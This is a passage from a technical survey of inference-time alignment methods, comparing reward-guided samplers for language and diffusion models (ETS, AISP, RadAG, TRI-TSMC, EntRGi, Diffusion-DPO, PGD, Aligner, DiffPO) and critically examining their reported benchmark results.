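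The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B, with running time relative to a single answer. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method popular for reasoning tasks. In the faster version of ETS, a 1.7-billion-parameter model generates the trial completions, and importance weights correct for the difference between the two models.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA (science) | HumanEval (coding) | Time |
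|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 60.0 | 89.4 | 34.3 | 58.5 | 1× |
| Best-of-N | 65.2 | 94.1 | 38.9 | 67.1 | 5.2× |
| ETS | 72.4 | 94.2 | 38.4 | 71.3 | 7.4× |
| ETS, small model for trials | 66.2 | 91.8 | 38.9 | 68.9 | 5.3× |
| Trained with GRPO | 69.2 | 91.0 | 37.9 | 65.9 | 1× |

ETS scored higher than the GRPO model on all four tests, but the comparison favours it in several ways. The GRPO model trained for only 205 steps, and only on mathematics problems, so its science and coding scores measure how well that training carried over to other subjects. Li and colleagues also chose the temperature and the number of candidates separately for each benchmark, and cut answers off at 512 tokens. When they allowed 1,024 tokens on MATH500, ETS lost its lead, with 77.0% for GRPO, 76.8% for ETS and 76.2% for best-of-N. On the harder AIME24 competition problems, with up to 6,144 tokens, GRPO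 reached 21.6% and standard ETS 18.5%. The faster version of ETS reached 22.4% because its speed allowed more trials.

On the diffusion language model LLaDA, ETS averaged 51.0% over the same four tests. A preference-trained version of the model averaged 46.4%, slightly below the untrained model's 46.7%.

The reward matters at least as much as the sampler. On GSM8K, ETS scored 94.2% with the majority-vote reward and 97.6% with a reward that used the correct answers. With rewards based on the model's confidence in its own wording, it scored between 88.7% and 89.5%, about the same as a single answer. A majority vote needs answers that can be checked for a match, so it has no obvious equivalent for advice or an essay. ETS could use a preference reward model instead, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

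### Moving through a continuous space

A language model's internal numbers allow a more directed search than tokens do, because the numbers can change by any small amount, while a sampler that works with tokens can only jump from one text to another.

Simple Energy Adaptation, a method from 2025, uses gradients. It represents a draft as a table of scores for every token at every position, which can vary smoothly, and defines an energy $E = -\log \pi_{\text{ref}} - r/\beta$. Low energy corresponds to high probability under π*. The method then repeatedly moves the whole draft a little way downhill and adds random noise, a procedure called Langevin dynamics:

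$$y \leftarrow y - \eta \nabla E(y) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is random noise. Every position can improve at once, and the search doesn't rely on the reference model producing a good answer by chance. But computing the gradient requires the weights of both the answering model and the reward model. Most points in the continuous space also don't correspond to any text, so the final draft has to be converted back into tokens, and a guarantee for the continuous space doesn't necessarily apply to the resulting answer.

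*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) presents AISP, a method that doesn't use gradients. A pre-logit is the list of numbers that a model computes just before its last layer turns them into token scores. In each round, AISP adds random noise to the pre-logits at every position, generates 32 answers and scores them. It then averages the noise, giving more weight to the noise behind high-scoring answers, and centres the next round's noise on that average. If two answers had rewards of 1 and 3 at β = 1, the noise behind the better one would get 88% of the weight in the first round. After 32 rounds, AISP returns the highest-scoring answer from any round.

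Kanai and colleagues compared AISP with best-of-1,024, which uses the same number of answers, across three answering models, two reward models and two datasets. AISP achieved a higher average reward in all 12 combinations, although it was behind in the early rounds of the run they plotted. The improvement in judged quality was smaller. Averaged over the 12 combinations, GPT-4 preferred AISP's answer 43% of the time and the best-of-N answer 38% of the time, and the rest were ties.

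AISP requires no training and no access to the reward model's weights, but it needs access to the answering model's internals, so it won't work through an ordinary API. Its rounds must run one after another, though a server can fill the waiting time with other users' prompts. In one test of this approach, with a smaller budget and prompts grouped by similar length, AISP took 8% longer than best-of-N. Its theory concerns noise around the model's most likely tokens rather than the model's normal sampling distribution, so the target isn't quite π*.

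### What convergence leaves open

Several of these samplers are asymptotically correct, which means that with more computation, such as extra Markov chain steps, their samples approach π* for the β that the user chose. This is an advantage over best-of-N, which has no fixed target. Faria and Smith estimate that best-of-N behaves roughly like RLHF with a β that shrinks as N grows, so extra draws keep increasing the reward model's influence. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a β of about 0.45 for 64 draws and 0.32 for 1,024.

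The guarantee sets no limit on how many steps a chain needs. If good answers have a probability of one in 10,000 and each proposal is a fresh draw, a chain needs 10,000 proposals on average to find a good answer, the same as best-of-N. Methods that work on parts of an answer can be much faster, but only if the scores reflect partial progress. It is also hard to tell when a chain has run long enough, because one stuck among similar answers can look as settled as one that has reached the target.

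More computation can't correct errors in the reward model either. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives A, the worst of the three answers, a reward of 3 instead of 0. At β = 1, a perfect sampler then returns A 93% of the time, up from 70% for the reference model. Best-of-4 returns A 99% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% with more draws, while the perfect sampler's rate stays at 93%.

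## Steering diffusion models with a reward

A diffusion model works on the whole image at every denoising step, so a reward can influence the result long before the image is finished. Running more steps also improves images, but Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* that the gains flatten after a few dozen. To benefit from further computation, a method has to choose among possible images, and it can use a reward to do so.

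### The reward-tilted denoising step

Each denoising step draws a slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ at random, usually from a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, show which steps produce the target distribution π* at the end:

$$p^*(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\, e^{V(x_{t-1})/\beta}, \qquad V(x_{t-1}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\left[ e^{r(x_0)/\beta} \mid x_{t-1} \right]$$

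This is the rule for exact guidance of a language model, with a noisy image in place of an unfinished answer. As before, nobody knows $V$ exactly. Guidance is also harder for images because the next image can be any point in a continuous space, so there is no finite list of options to reweight as there is with tokens.

### Scoring an unfinished image

The usual estimate of $V$ comes from the network's own guess at the finished image. The network predicts the noise in $x_t$, and subtracting that noise gives

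$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

A reward model then scores $\hat x_0$ as if it were a finished image. But a well-trained network's guess is the average of all the clean images that $x_t$ could still become. If a dog could end up on the left or on the right, the average contains two faint dogs. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to end up black (−1) or white (1), and the reward is 1 for both and 0 for grey. The guess is grey and scores 0, although every possible outcome scores 1. When little noise remains, few outcomes are possible, so the guess is close to a real image and its score is more reliable.

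*Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) describes a problem with ICEdit, an image editor. ICEdit makes a quick version from each of several starting noises, has a multimodal language model pick the best, and finishes only that one. The choice is unreliable because the quick versions are often still noisy, and most models used as judges are designed for clean images. More denoising steps before the choice make it more accurate but use up the time that choosing early was meant to save.

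Another option is to train a value function on noisy images, much as Controlled Decoding does on unfinished answers. Uehara and colleagues describe a version that learns to predict $e^{r/\beta}$ instead of the average reward. Most image generators work on a compressed version of the image, which has to be decoded into pixels before an ordinary reward model can score it. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) avoids this step by training a scorer on the internal states of one-step generators. The scorer cut the time for generating and scoring by 63.3% compared with a standard multimodal judge.

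### Searching over the starting noise

Many samplers add no randomness after the start, so the starting noise fully determines the image. Some starting noises give better images than others, and the simplest search is best-of-N with a new starting noise for each draw. Ma and colleagues also test a local search:

1. Draw one starting noise.
2. Draw N others at a fixed distance from it.
3. Generate an image from each and score it.
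4. Move to the best one and repeat from step 2.

A third version searches during denoising. It pauses at an intermediate noise level, makes several copies of each partial image with different noise added, continues denoising each copy, and keeps the most promising ones.

None of these searches needs a differentiable reward, so the score can come from any program or model. Using gradients would mean passing them back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of time and memory. Ma and colleagues found that using gradients brought no significant advantage on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images.

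The bias comes from the scorer. When Ma and colleagues selected images by a classifier's confidence in the requested label, the images became easier to recognise but much less varied, because the classifier scores each image separately. They call this verifier hacking and propose local search partly because it changes the noise only a little in each round. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) reports the same problem in autoregressive image models, where improving one score can lower another. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) notes that search needs more tuning than training-based methods, and that the resulting images could serve as adversarial examples, which exploit a scorer's weaknesses.

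### Following the reward's gradient

If the reward is differentiable, its gradient shows how to change the image to raise the score. Over one small denoising step, $V$ is close to a straight line. Multiplying a normal distribution by the exponential of a straight line shifts its mean and leaves its variance alone, so the tilted step becomes

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}\nabla V(x_t),\; \sigma^2\right)$$

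where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the ordinary step. Suppose a pixel's next value has mean 0.50 and variance 0.01, and $V$ rises by 2 per unit of brightness. The mean moves to 0.54 at β = 0.5 and to 0.70 at β = 0.1.

The result is biased when steps are too large for the straight-line approximation or when the gradient comes from a misleading early guess. Some rewards have no usable gradient. Uehara and colleagues give the example of molecular design, where the score often comes from a physics simulation.

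The reward can be a hand-written formula instead of a learned model of preferences. *InfSplign* (Rastegar, Chatalbasheva and colleagues, 2025) uses such a formula to put objects where the prompt asks. For "a potted plant to the right of a clock", it locates each object from the network's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the image responds to each word. The formula penalises the image if the plant's centre is not far enough to the right of the clock's, and its gradient adjusts the next step.

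### RadAG

Standard gradient guidance, known as diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), sends the gradient back through the reward model, the decoder and the whole generator at every step. *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) avoids most of this computation by sending the gradient back only as far as one late block of the network.

They build on classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely. It runs the network with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. RadAG replaces the prediction made without the prompt by one that is deliberately worse according to the reward:

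1. Run the network normally to get a prediction $v$, and score the resulting guess at the finished image.
2. Compute how the score depends on the attention logits in the chosen block. These numbers determine how much each part of the image draws on every other part.
3. Change the logits in the direction that lowers the score, and rerun the network from that block onwards to get a worse prediction $v_{\text{adv}}$.
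4. Take the denoising step with $v + w\,(v - v_{\text{adv}})$, where $w$ sets the strength.

Jeon and Kim prove that if a small change in step 3 lowers the reward of the guess by a small amount Δ, step 4 raises it by about $w\Delta$.

The main tests used FLUX.2-klein, an image model that needs only four denoising steps. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter version on 5,000 captions. The left half shows guidance by PickScore, a model of human preference, and the right half shows guidance by a model of aesthetic quality. None of the methods used ImageReward, another preference model, for guidance. SVDD-PM samples several candidates at each step and favours those with the best-scoring guesses, while the other baselines use gradients.

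| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 22.89 | 1.071 | 5.29 | 1.071 |
| DPS | 23.03 | 1.087 | 5.34 | 1.073 |
| SVDD-PM | 23.39 | 1.138 | 5.57 | 1.079 |
| FreeDoM | 24.21 | 1.107 | 6.15 | 1.026 |
| NoiseTilt | 24.95 | 1.159 | 6.38 | 1.095 |
| RadAG | 25.29 | 1.195 | 6.52 | 1.107 |
| RadAG+ | 25.83 | 1.216 | 6.73 | 1.099 |

RadAG raised the reward used to guide it more than any baseline did, and ImageReward also rose. The ImageReward gain was much smaller under aesthetic guidance, where FreeDoM lowered ImageReward while considerably raising the aesthetic score. RadAG+ adds two refinements borrowed from classifier-free guidance. All these scores come from models, and preference models may fail in the same ways.

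RadAG took 30% to 65% less time than the other reward-based methods, mainly because its backward pass through the generator was more than six times faster than in DPS. It still took 1.86 seconds per image, compared with 0.61 for ordinary generation. The exact place of the change matters less than the theory might suggest, since altering the output of the attention layer instead of the logits gave a slightly higher PickScore in the same test, 25.43 against 25.29.

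### Keeping a population of partial images

Sequential Monte Carlo, which copies promising partial samples and drops the rest, also works on partly denoised images, and the reward doesn't have to be differentiable. But in practice people can run only four or eight images at once, which is too few for errors in the value estimates to cancel fully.

Small populations also lose variety. A common measure of variety is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which equals the number of images when all the weights are the same. Four images with values of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 have an effective sample size of 3.8 at β = 1 but only 1.3 at β = 0.1, where most copies come from a single image. When β is small, Uehara and colleagues instead recommend drawing several candidates for each image and choosing only among those, so that no image can replace the others.

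Resampling also takes effect only after the reference model has produced the images, so if good images are rare, the whole population may be poor. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes how the sampler proposes images. Its method, TRI-TSMC, multiplies the probability of each possible next image by a learned "twisting function". The ideal twisting function is $e^{V/\beta}$, the factor in the reward-tilted step. With it, every path has the same remaining weight, so resampling is unnecessary.

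The method learns the twisting function in rounds:

1. Generate a small population with the current twisting function.
2. Give each path a weight for how much likelier it is under the target than under the current sampler.
3. Raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, chosen to keep the reweighted paths within a fixed KL divergence of the current ones. This limit is the "trust region".
4. Train the twisting function to make the reweighted paths more likely, and start again.

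Step 3 reduces how much one lucky path can dominate the training. If two paths have weights of 1 and 100, the better one counts for 99% of the total. Raising the weights to the power 0.5 makes them 1 and 10, which lowers its share to 91%.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open image model, with ImageReward as the reward. GenEval measures how often the image contains the things described in the prompt, and HPS is a preference model separate from ImageReward. FK-Steering is sequential Monte Carlo without a learned twisting function. Diffusion-DPO, explained below, changes the model's weights.

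| Method | Images per prompt | ImageReward | GenEval (%) | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 0.233 | 42.8 | 0.246 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 1 | 0.359 | 44.1 | 0.256 |
| Best-of-N | 4 | 0.750 | 59.9 | 0.267 |
| Best-of-N | 8 | 0.945 | 67.0 | 0.276 |
| FK-Steering | 4 | 0.718 | 55.3 | 0.261 |
| FK-Steering | 8 | 0.930 | 63.0 | 0.270 |
| TRI-TSMC | 8 (two rounds of 4) | 0.979 | 60.1 | 0.270 |

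TRI-TSMC had the highest ImageReward, but best-of-8 did better on both measures not used for steering. Best-of-N also beat FK-Steering on every measure at equal numbers of images. On this evidence, a more sophisticated sampler mostly finds images that score slightly higher on the reward model used to steer it. The comparison is also by number of images rather than time, so it excludes the time spent training the twisting function.

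### Diffusion language models

At each step, a masked diffusion language model predicts a probability distribution over tokens for every blank, then fills in a few, typically those with the lowest entropy. Methods that need only reward scores, such as Li and colleagues' ETS, work directly on these models.

Wang and colleagues also used TRI-TSMC to make a small masked model more fluent, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when another language model assigns the text a higher probability. Perplexity fell from 104.4 without steering to 36.7 with FK-Steering and 29.8 with TRI-TSMC, at the same total number of samples. But the text became more repetitive, with the share of distinct two-word sequences falling from 92% to 83% with FK-Steering and 77% with TRI-TSMC. Fluency is also a much narrower goal than human preference.

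Gradients are harder to use, because they can't pass through the choice of a token. The reward model does turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can vary smoothly, and earlier methods used this in two ways:

- Soft embeddings average the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient flows freely, but the reward model sees inputs that correspond to no real word.
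- The straight-through method, used in a system called APS, samples a real token and scores that. It then applies the gradient as if the input had been the soft embedding. The reward model sees real words, but the gradient belongs to a different input from the one being adjusted.

EntRGi, introduced by Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, blends the two at each position:

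$$e = (1-w)\,e_{\text{soft}} + w\,e_{\text{sampled}}, \qquad w = \frac{H}{\log K}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the predicted distribution and $K$ is the vocabulary size. The weight $w$ is close to 0 when the model is nearly certain, since the soft embedding is then already close to a real token. As the model becomes very uncertain, $w$ approaches 1 and the reward model receives mostly a sampled token. At each denoising step, EntRGi scores the blended answer, adjusts the predicted probabilities along the gradient, and repeats this three times before filling in any blanks.

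In the experiments $\log K$ was about 11, so a position with an entropy of 5.5, roughly an even choice among 245 tokens, has a weight of 0.5. An even choice between two tokens has a weight of only 0.06. If the two tokens are "safe" and "dangerous", the reward model receives an input close to the midpoint of their embeddings, which the blend is supposed to prevent. The justification for the formula depends on soft embeddings staying near real tokens when entropy is low, and they may not when the few likely tokens have very different meanings.

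The table shows results for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, on prompts from three benchmarks. Each method generated four answers per prompt. "Reward" is the highest of the four answers' scores from the reward model used for guidance, and "judge" is the score from a separate 72-billion-parameter model.

| Method | RewardBench 2: reward | Judge | JudgeBench: reward | Judge | RM-Bench: reward | Judge |
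|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 1.65 | 3.91 | 5.11 | 4.02 |
| Soft embeddings | 3.95 | 4.22 | 2.30 | 3.97 | 5.45 | 4.02 |
| APS | 3.62 | 4.22 | 1.87 | 3.93 | 5.11 | 4.00 |
| EntRGi | 3.91 | 4.25 | 2.44 | 3.98 | 5.70 | 4.04 |

Gradient guidance clearly raised the reward, but the judge's scores improved much less. EntRGi's lead over plain soft embeddings was at most 0.03 on the judge's scale, about the size of the reported uncertainty. Best-of-4 used less computation than gradient guidance because it didn't backpropagate through the reward model. Adding gradient steps helped at first, but beyond four per denoising step the judge's scores collapsed, a sign of over-optimisation.

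EntRGi also worked when the diffusion model and the reward model had different vocabularies. With LLaDA-8B, only about half of the tokens matched those of the reward models, and the unmatched tokens contributed no gradient. EntRGi still achieved the highest reward on all three benchmarks with both reward models.

### Diffusion-DPO and reinforcement learning

Preference training can change a diffusion model's weights instead. Ordinary DPO compares the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, but the probability of an image is impractical to compute, because it sums over every sequence of noisy images that could lead to it. Diffusion-DPO replaces the comparison with one between denoising errors. It adds noise $\epsilon$ to an image and measures how much worse the model in training predicts that noise than the reference model does:

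$$d(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(-c\,[\,d(x_{\text{chosen}}) - d(x_{\text{rejected}})\,]\big)$$

The factor $c$ combines β with the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. The loss falls when the model improves at denoising the chosen image relative to the rejected one. With $c = 5{,}000$, an error 0.0001 lower on the chosen image and 0.0001 higher on the rejected one gives an implied preference of $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so tiny differences in error are enough to produce a clear preference.

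Reinforcement learning treats each denoising step as a decision and rewards the finished image. Uehara and colleagues explain that the standard objective subtracts β times the KL divergence at each step, and that its ideal solution is again π*. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, but when it is, some methods backpropagate its gradient through the denoising steps to update the weights.

Both kinds of training produce a model that generates images at normal speed, but a new reward generally means training again. The table for TRI-TSMC reports an ImageReward of 0.359 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.750 for best-of-4, a steering method, but the comparison is uneven. Diffusion-DPO generated only one image, while best-of-4 chose from four using the same score that the table reports. Wang and colleagues did not test best-of-4 on the Diffusion-DPO model, which would have been a fairer comparison.

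### A preference-tuned model as the guide

Training and steering can also work together. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, start from the observation that Diffusion-DPO can overfit. In a toy example with eight clusters of points, four of them preferred, long training made the model lose some of the clusters it should have kept. Their remedy, preference-guided diffusion (PGD), trains the model only lightly and exaggerates the effect during generation:

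$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

A weight $w$ of 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the tuned model, and larger values extrapolate past the tuned model. If the tuned model had reached π*, its probabilities would differ from the reference model's by a factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant. Raising that factor to the power $w$ gives $e^{wr/\beta}$, the factor for a β $w$ times smaller. PGD therefore lets users adjust β after training, though only approximately, because combining predictions at each noisy step does not exactly reproduce the new target.

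A variant called contrastive PGD (cPGD) trains one copy of the model on preferred images and another on rejected ones, both with the ordinary denoising loss instead of DPO. It then uses the difference between their predictions as the guide.

The table shows the percentage of each system's images that reward models scored higher than those of the original, untuned model. Each figure is an average over six reward models and two sets of prompts. SDXL is a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), and SPO is a method that trains additional reward models during fine-tuning.

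| Model being guided | No guide | PGD | cPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 50.0 | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| SDXL with Diffusion-DPO | 65.2 | 74.8 | 71.2 |
| SDXL with SPO | 76.9 | 80.6 | 82.2 |
| SD1.5 | 50.0 | 63.7 | 68.8 |
| SD1.5 with Diffusion-DPO | 63.8 | 66.1 | 71.6 |
| SD1.5 with SPO | 61.0 | 66.2 | 71.7 |

On SDXL, PGD with the original model did better than Diffusion-DPO alone, while on SD1.5 the two performed equally well. SPO also changes the weights, and it beat PGD on SDXL without using a guide. Adding a guide improved every tuned model in the table, so guidance seems most useful here as a supplement to training. Some of PGD's lead over Diffusion-DPO may come from its learning rate, which Jiang and colleagues set about 20 times lower than the one used for the published Diffusion-DPO model.

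Scores improved up to a guidance weight of about 6 and then fell as the images became less natural and eventually chaotic. PGD doubles the generation time because it runs two networks at each step.

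## DiffPO: rewriting answers in the style of a denoising process

In DiffPO, an aligner model rewrites another model's finished answer as if it were a noisy draft. An earlier method, Aligner, used the same two-model arrangement without the comparison to denoising.

### Aligner: learning to correct

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained small models to correct the answers of other models. They took 27,000 questions, collected answers from several open models, and had GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revise them to be more helpful, harmless and honest. Answers that already met the standard stayed as they were. The aligner $\mu$ reads the question $x$ and the original answer $y_o$, and learns to write the corrected answer $y_c$ by minimising

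$$-\log \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x)$$

This is ordinary supervised training with the draft added to the input. A warm-up stage, in which the aligner learned only to copy answers unchanged, improved the results.

Only text passes between the two models, so an aligner works with models behind an API, and one aligner can serve many models. Ji and colleagues tested theirs on 11 models. In the abstract, they report that the 7-billion-parameter version improved helpfulness by 68.9% on average, but that figure comes from tests of empathy and dialogue summaries. On two sets of safety-related questions, the average gain was 21.9% for helpfulness and 23.8% for harmlessness, and Llama2-70B-Chat became less helpful on one set.

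The most interesting result is on AlpacaEval 2, where a 2-billion-parameter aligner raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%. A model that small could not have written such answers alone, so the gain almost certainly came from editing. DiffPO's results are harder to interpret because its best aligner is itself a strong assistant.

### How DiffPO makes its training data

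Chen, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DiffPO*, replaced the revised answers with ranked ones:

1. Take a prompt from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions.
2. Get one answer from each of six models: two versions of Llama-3-8B, two of Mistral-7B, and the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.
3. Score the six answers with ArmoRM, a reward model.
4. Use the highest-scoring answer as the target and the other five as drafts.

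Each training step uses one of the five drafts, chosen at random, and trains the aligner to turn it into the target. Chen and colleagues trained three aligners, starting from Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, and padded or cut all answers to 256 tokens.

Six models independently wrote the ranked answers that DiffPO calls a trajectory from unaligned to aligned text. The best answer was not made by revising the draft paired with it, and may differ from that draft in structure, examples and even conclusion. Unlike Aligner's training pairs, DiffPO's pairs show a worse answer and a better one without showing how to edit the first into the second.

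### Parallel decoding

Instead of writing one token at a time, DiffPO uses parallel decoding, also called Jacobi decoding, which starts from a guess at the whole text:

1. Feed the prompt and the guess into the model.
2. At every position, find the most likely token given the prompt and the guess's earlier tokens. A single pass through the model does this for all positions.
3. Replace the guess with these tokens and repeat until nothing changes.

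*PredGen* (2025) gives the example of a guess that reads "Alice will have 3 apples, while Bob will have 1." when the model's own answer would give Alice 2. Parallel decoding corrects the sentence in two steps, while ordinary decoding would rewrite it token by token.

The first token is correct after one pass because it depends only on the prompt. The second is correct after at most two passes, and so on, as *XPress* (2026) explains. The final text is therefore the same as if the model had always chosen its most likely next token, and the starting guess affects only how long the process takes.

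DiffPO's published equations use the draft only as the starting guess, whereas Aligner keeps the draft in its input throughout. If DiffPO ran parallel decoding until nothing changed, it would therefore return the aligner's own answer to the prompt, whatever the draft was. The draft can affect the result only if decoding stops early, and Chen and colleagues don't state how many passes they run.

Parallel decoding also saves little time with an ordinary model, which rarely predicts a token correctly when the tokens before it are wrong. Kou, Hu and colleagues (2024) cite an average speed-up of only 1.05 times in *CLLMs*. They recorded the intermediate guesses a model makes during parallel decoding and trained it to predict the final text directly from any of them. After this consistency training, parallel decoding was 2.4 to 3.4 times as fast as ordinary decoding. *Fast and Accurate Causal Parallel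 Decoding using Jacobi Forcing* (2025) puts the speed-up lower, at up to twofold.

### The two training losses

DiffPO borrows consistency training but replaces the intermediate guesses with the worse answers. Its consistency loss compares two predictions at every position $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \sum_{i=1}^{256} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot \mid x, y^{\text{best}}_{<i}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^{\text{draft}}_{<i})\Big)$$

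Here $\pi_\theta$ is the aligner in training, and $\pi_{\text{frozen}}$ is a copy that the update does not change. The frozen copy receives the beginning of the best answer, the aligner receives the same number of tokens from the draft, and training moves the aligner's prediction towards the copy's.

Suppose the best answer begins "Mix the flour first" and the draft begins "You should sift everything". For the fourth word, the frozen copy is given "Mix the flour" and predicts "first". The aligner is given "You should sift" and is trained to predict "first" too. This makes more sense in Kou and colleagues' training, because the guesses and the final text come from the same decoding run and increasingly agree on their opening tokens. Two answers by different models needn't agree anywhere, so the most reliable way for the aligner to lower this loss may be to rely less on the draft and predict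 from the prompt.

The other part is the autoregressive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{256} \log \pi_\theta(y^{\text{best}}_i \mid x, y^{\text{best}}_{<i})$$

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} + 1000\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$. Chen and colleagues include $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}$ to preserve the aligner's ability to write ordinary text. This term contains no draft, so on its own it would fine-tune the aligner to answer prompts in the way that ArmoRM scored highest.

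Changing the weight of the consistency loss made little difference on AlpacaEval 2. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct writing the drafts, the 8B aligner scored 35.8% without the consistency loss and between 35.9% and 36.4% with weights from 10 to 1,000. With 805 prompts, the sampling error is about 1.5 points. MT-Bench scores rose from 6.75 to 7.02, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and *SimPO* (2024) warns that small differences on it may be random.

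### What DiffPO takes from diffusion

Like a diffusion model, DiffPO starts from a whole text and revises many positions at once. Consistency training also comes from image generation, where it lets a diffusion model produce a clean image in one or a few steps. The table shows how DiffPO and diffusion models differ.

| | Diffusion model | DiffPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random noise or a row of blanks | Another model's finished answer |
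| Damaged training examples | The target itself with noise or masks added | Worse answers, mostly by other models |
| Amount of damage | Set by a known schedule | Known only as a rank among the drafts |
| One step of generation | Usually a random draw of a slightly cleaner version | The most likely token at each position |

Most diffusion theory depends on the second and third rows, because the network learns to reverse a known process, but DiffPO has no such process. Chen and colleagues claim only a "formal resemblance" between parallel decoding and diffusion over discrete tokens.

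### Results on AlpacaEval 2

The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent for four answering models. "SFT" models were trained on example answers but not on preferences. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and divides an answer's log-probability by its length. MetaAligner is another aligner, designed to handle several objectives at once.

| Method | Llama-3-8B-SFT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
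|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers | 22.1 | 36.8 | 20.2 | 32.8 |
| DPO | 29.8 | 47.2 | 31.3 | 35.6 |
| SimPO | 32.3 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 35.8 |
| Best-of-4 | 35.1 | 45.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Aligner, 7B | 20.4 | 32.5 | 18.3 | 28.9 |
| MetaAligner, 7B | 19.8 | 20.8 | 12.4 | 18.6 |
| DiffPO, 8B | 36.2 | 36.4 | 34.4 | 35.9 |
| DiffPO, 9B | 49.7 | 55.8 | 49.0 | 56.2 |

The 9B aligner beats every other method, including DPO and SimPO, on all four models. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that DiffPO outperforms training-based methods, with the added advantage that one aligner works with every model.

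The older aligners made every model worse, which conflicts with the gain Ji and colleagues reported for GPT-4 Turbo. One possible reason is that the 7B Aligner started from Llama 2, which is weaker than some of the models it corrected here. It also performed poorly in conversations. On MT-Bench, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.11 to 6.24 in the first turn and from 6.96 to 3.76 in the second.

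On HH-RLHF, a collection of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, DiffPO's 9B aligner also raised Llama-3-8B-SFT's scores, from 0.59 to 0.71 for helpfulness and from 0.91 to 0.98 for harmlessness. But these scores came from ArmoRM, which had also selected the target answers for DiffPO's training, so an aligner that had learned ArmoRM's mistakes would also score well. Even with this possible advantage, the aligner reached 0.72 for helpfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, below DPO at 0.74 and SimPO at 0.75.

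### How much of the answer is the aligner's own?

The 8B aligner started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scores 36.8% when it answers the prompts itself. After the aligner rewrites their answers, the four models in the table score between 34.4% and 36.4%, so none does better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct answering directly. Llama-3-8B-SFT gains 14 points and Llama-3-8B-Instruct gains nothing, as one would expect if the aligner were mostly replacing each draft with its own answer.

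The same pattern appears with the Gemma-based aligners and a wider range of answering models:

| Answering model | Own answers | With 2B aligner | With 9B aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.6 | 39.4 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.4 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.5 | 42.6 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0 | 43.9 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6 | 43.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.9 | not tested | 55.1 |
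| Llama-3-70B | 46.1 | not tested | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o | 53.6 | not tested | 58.9 |

The 2B aligner brings every model's score to around 40–44%, a large gain for the 1-billion-parameter Llama but a loss of eight points for Qwen2.5-14B. With the 9B aligner, all 16 answering models that Chen and colleagues tested score between 49% and 60%, although their scores before rewriting range from 16% to 55%. In a linear fit to the 16 results, each extra 10 points before rewriting goes with only about 2 extra points afterward. The figure would be 10 if the aligner improved every draft by the same amount, and 0 if it ignored the drafts.

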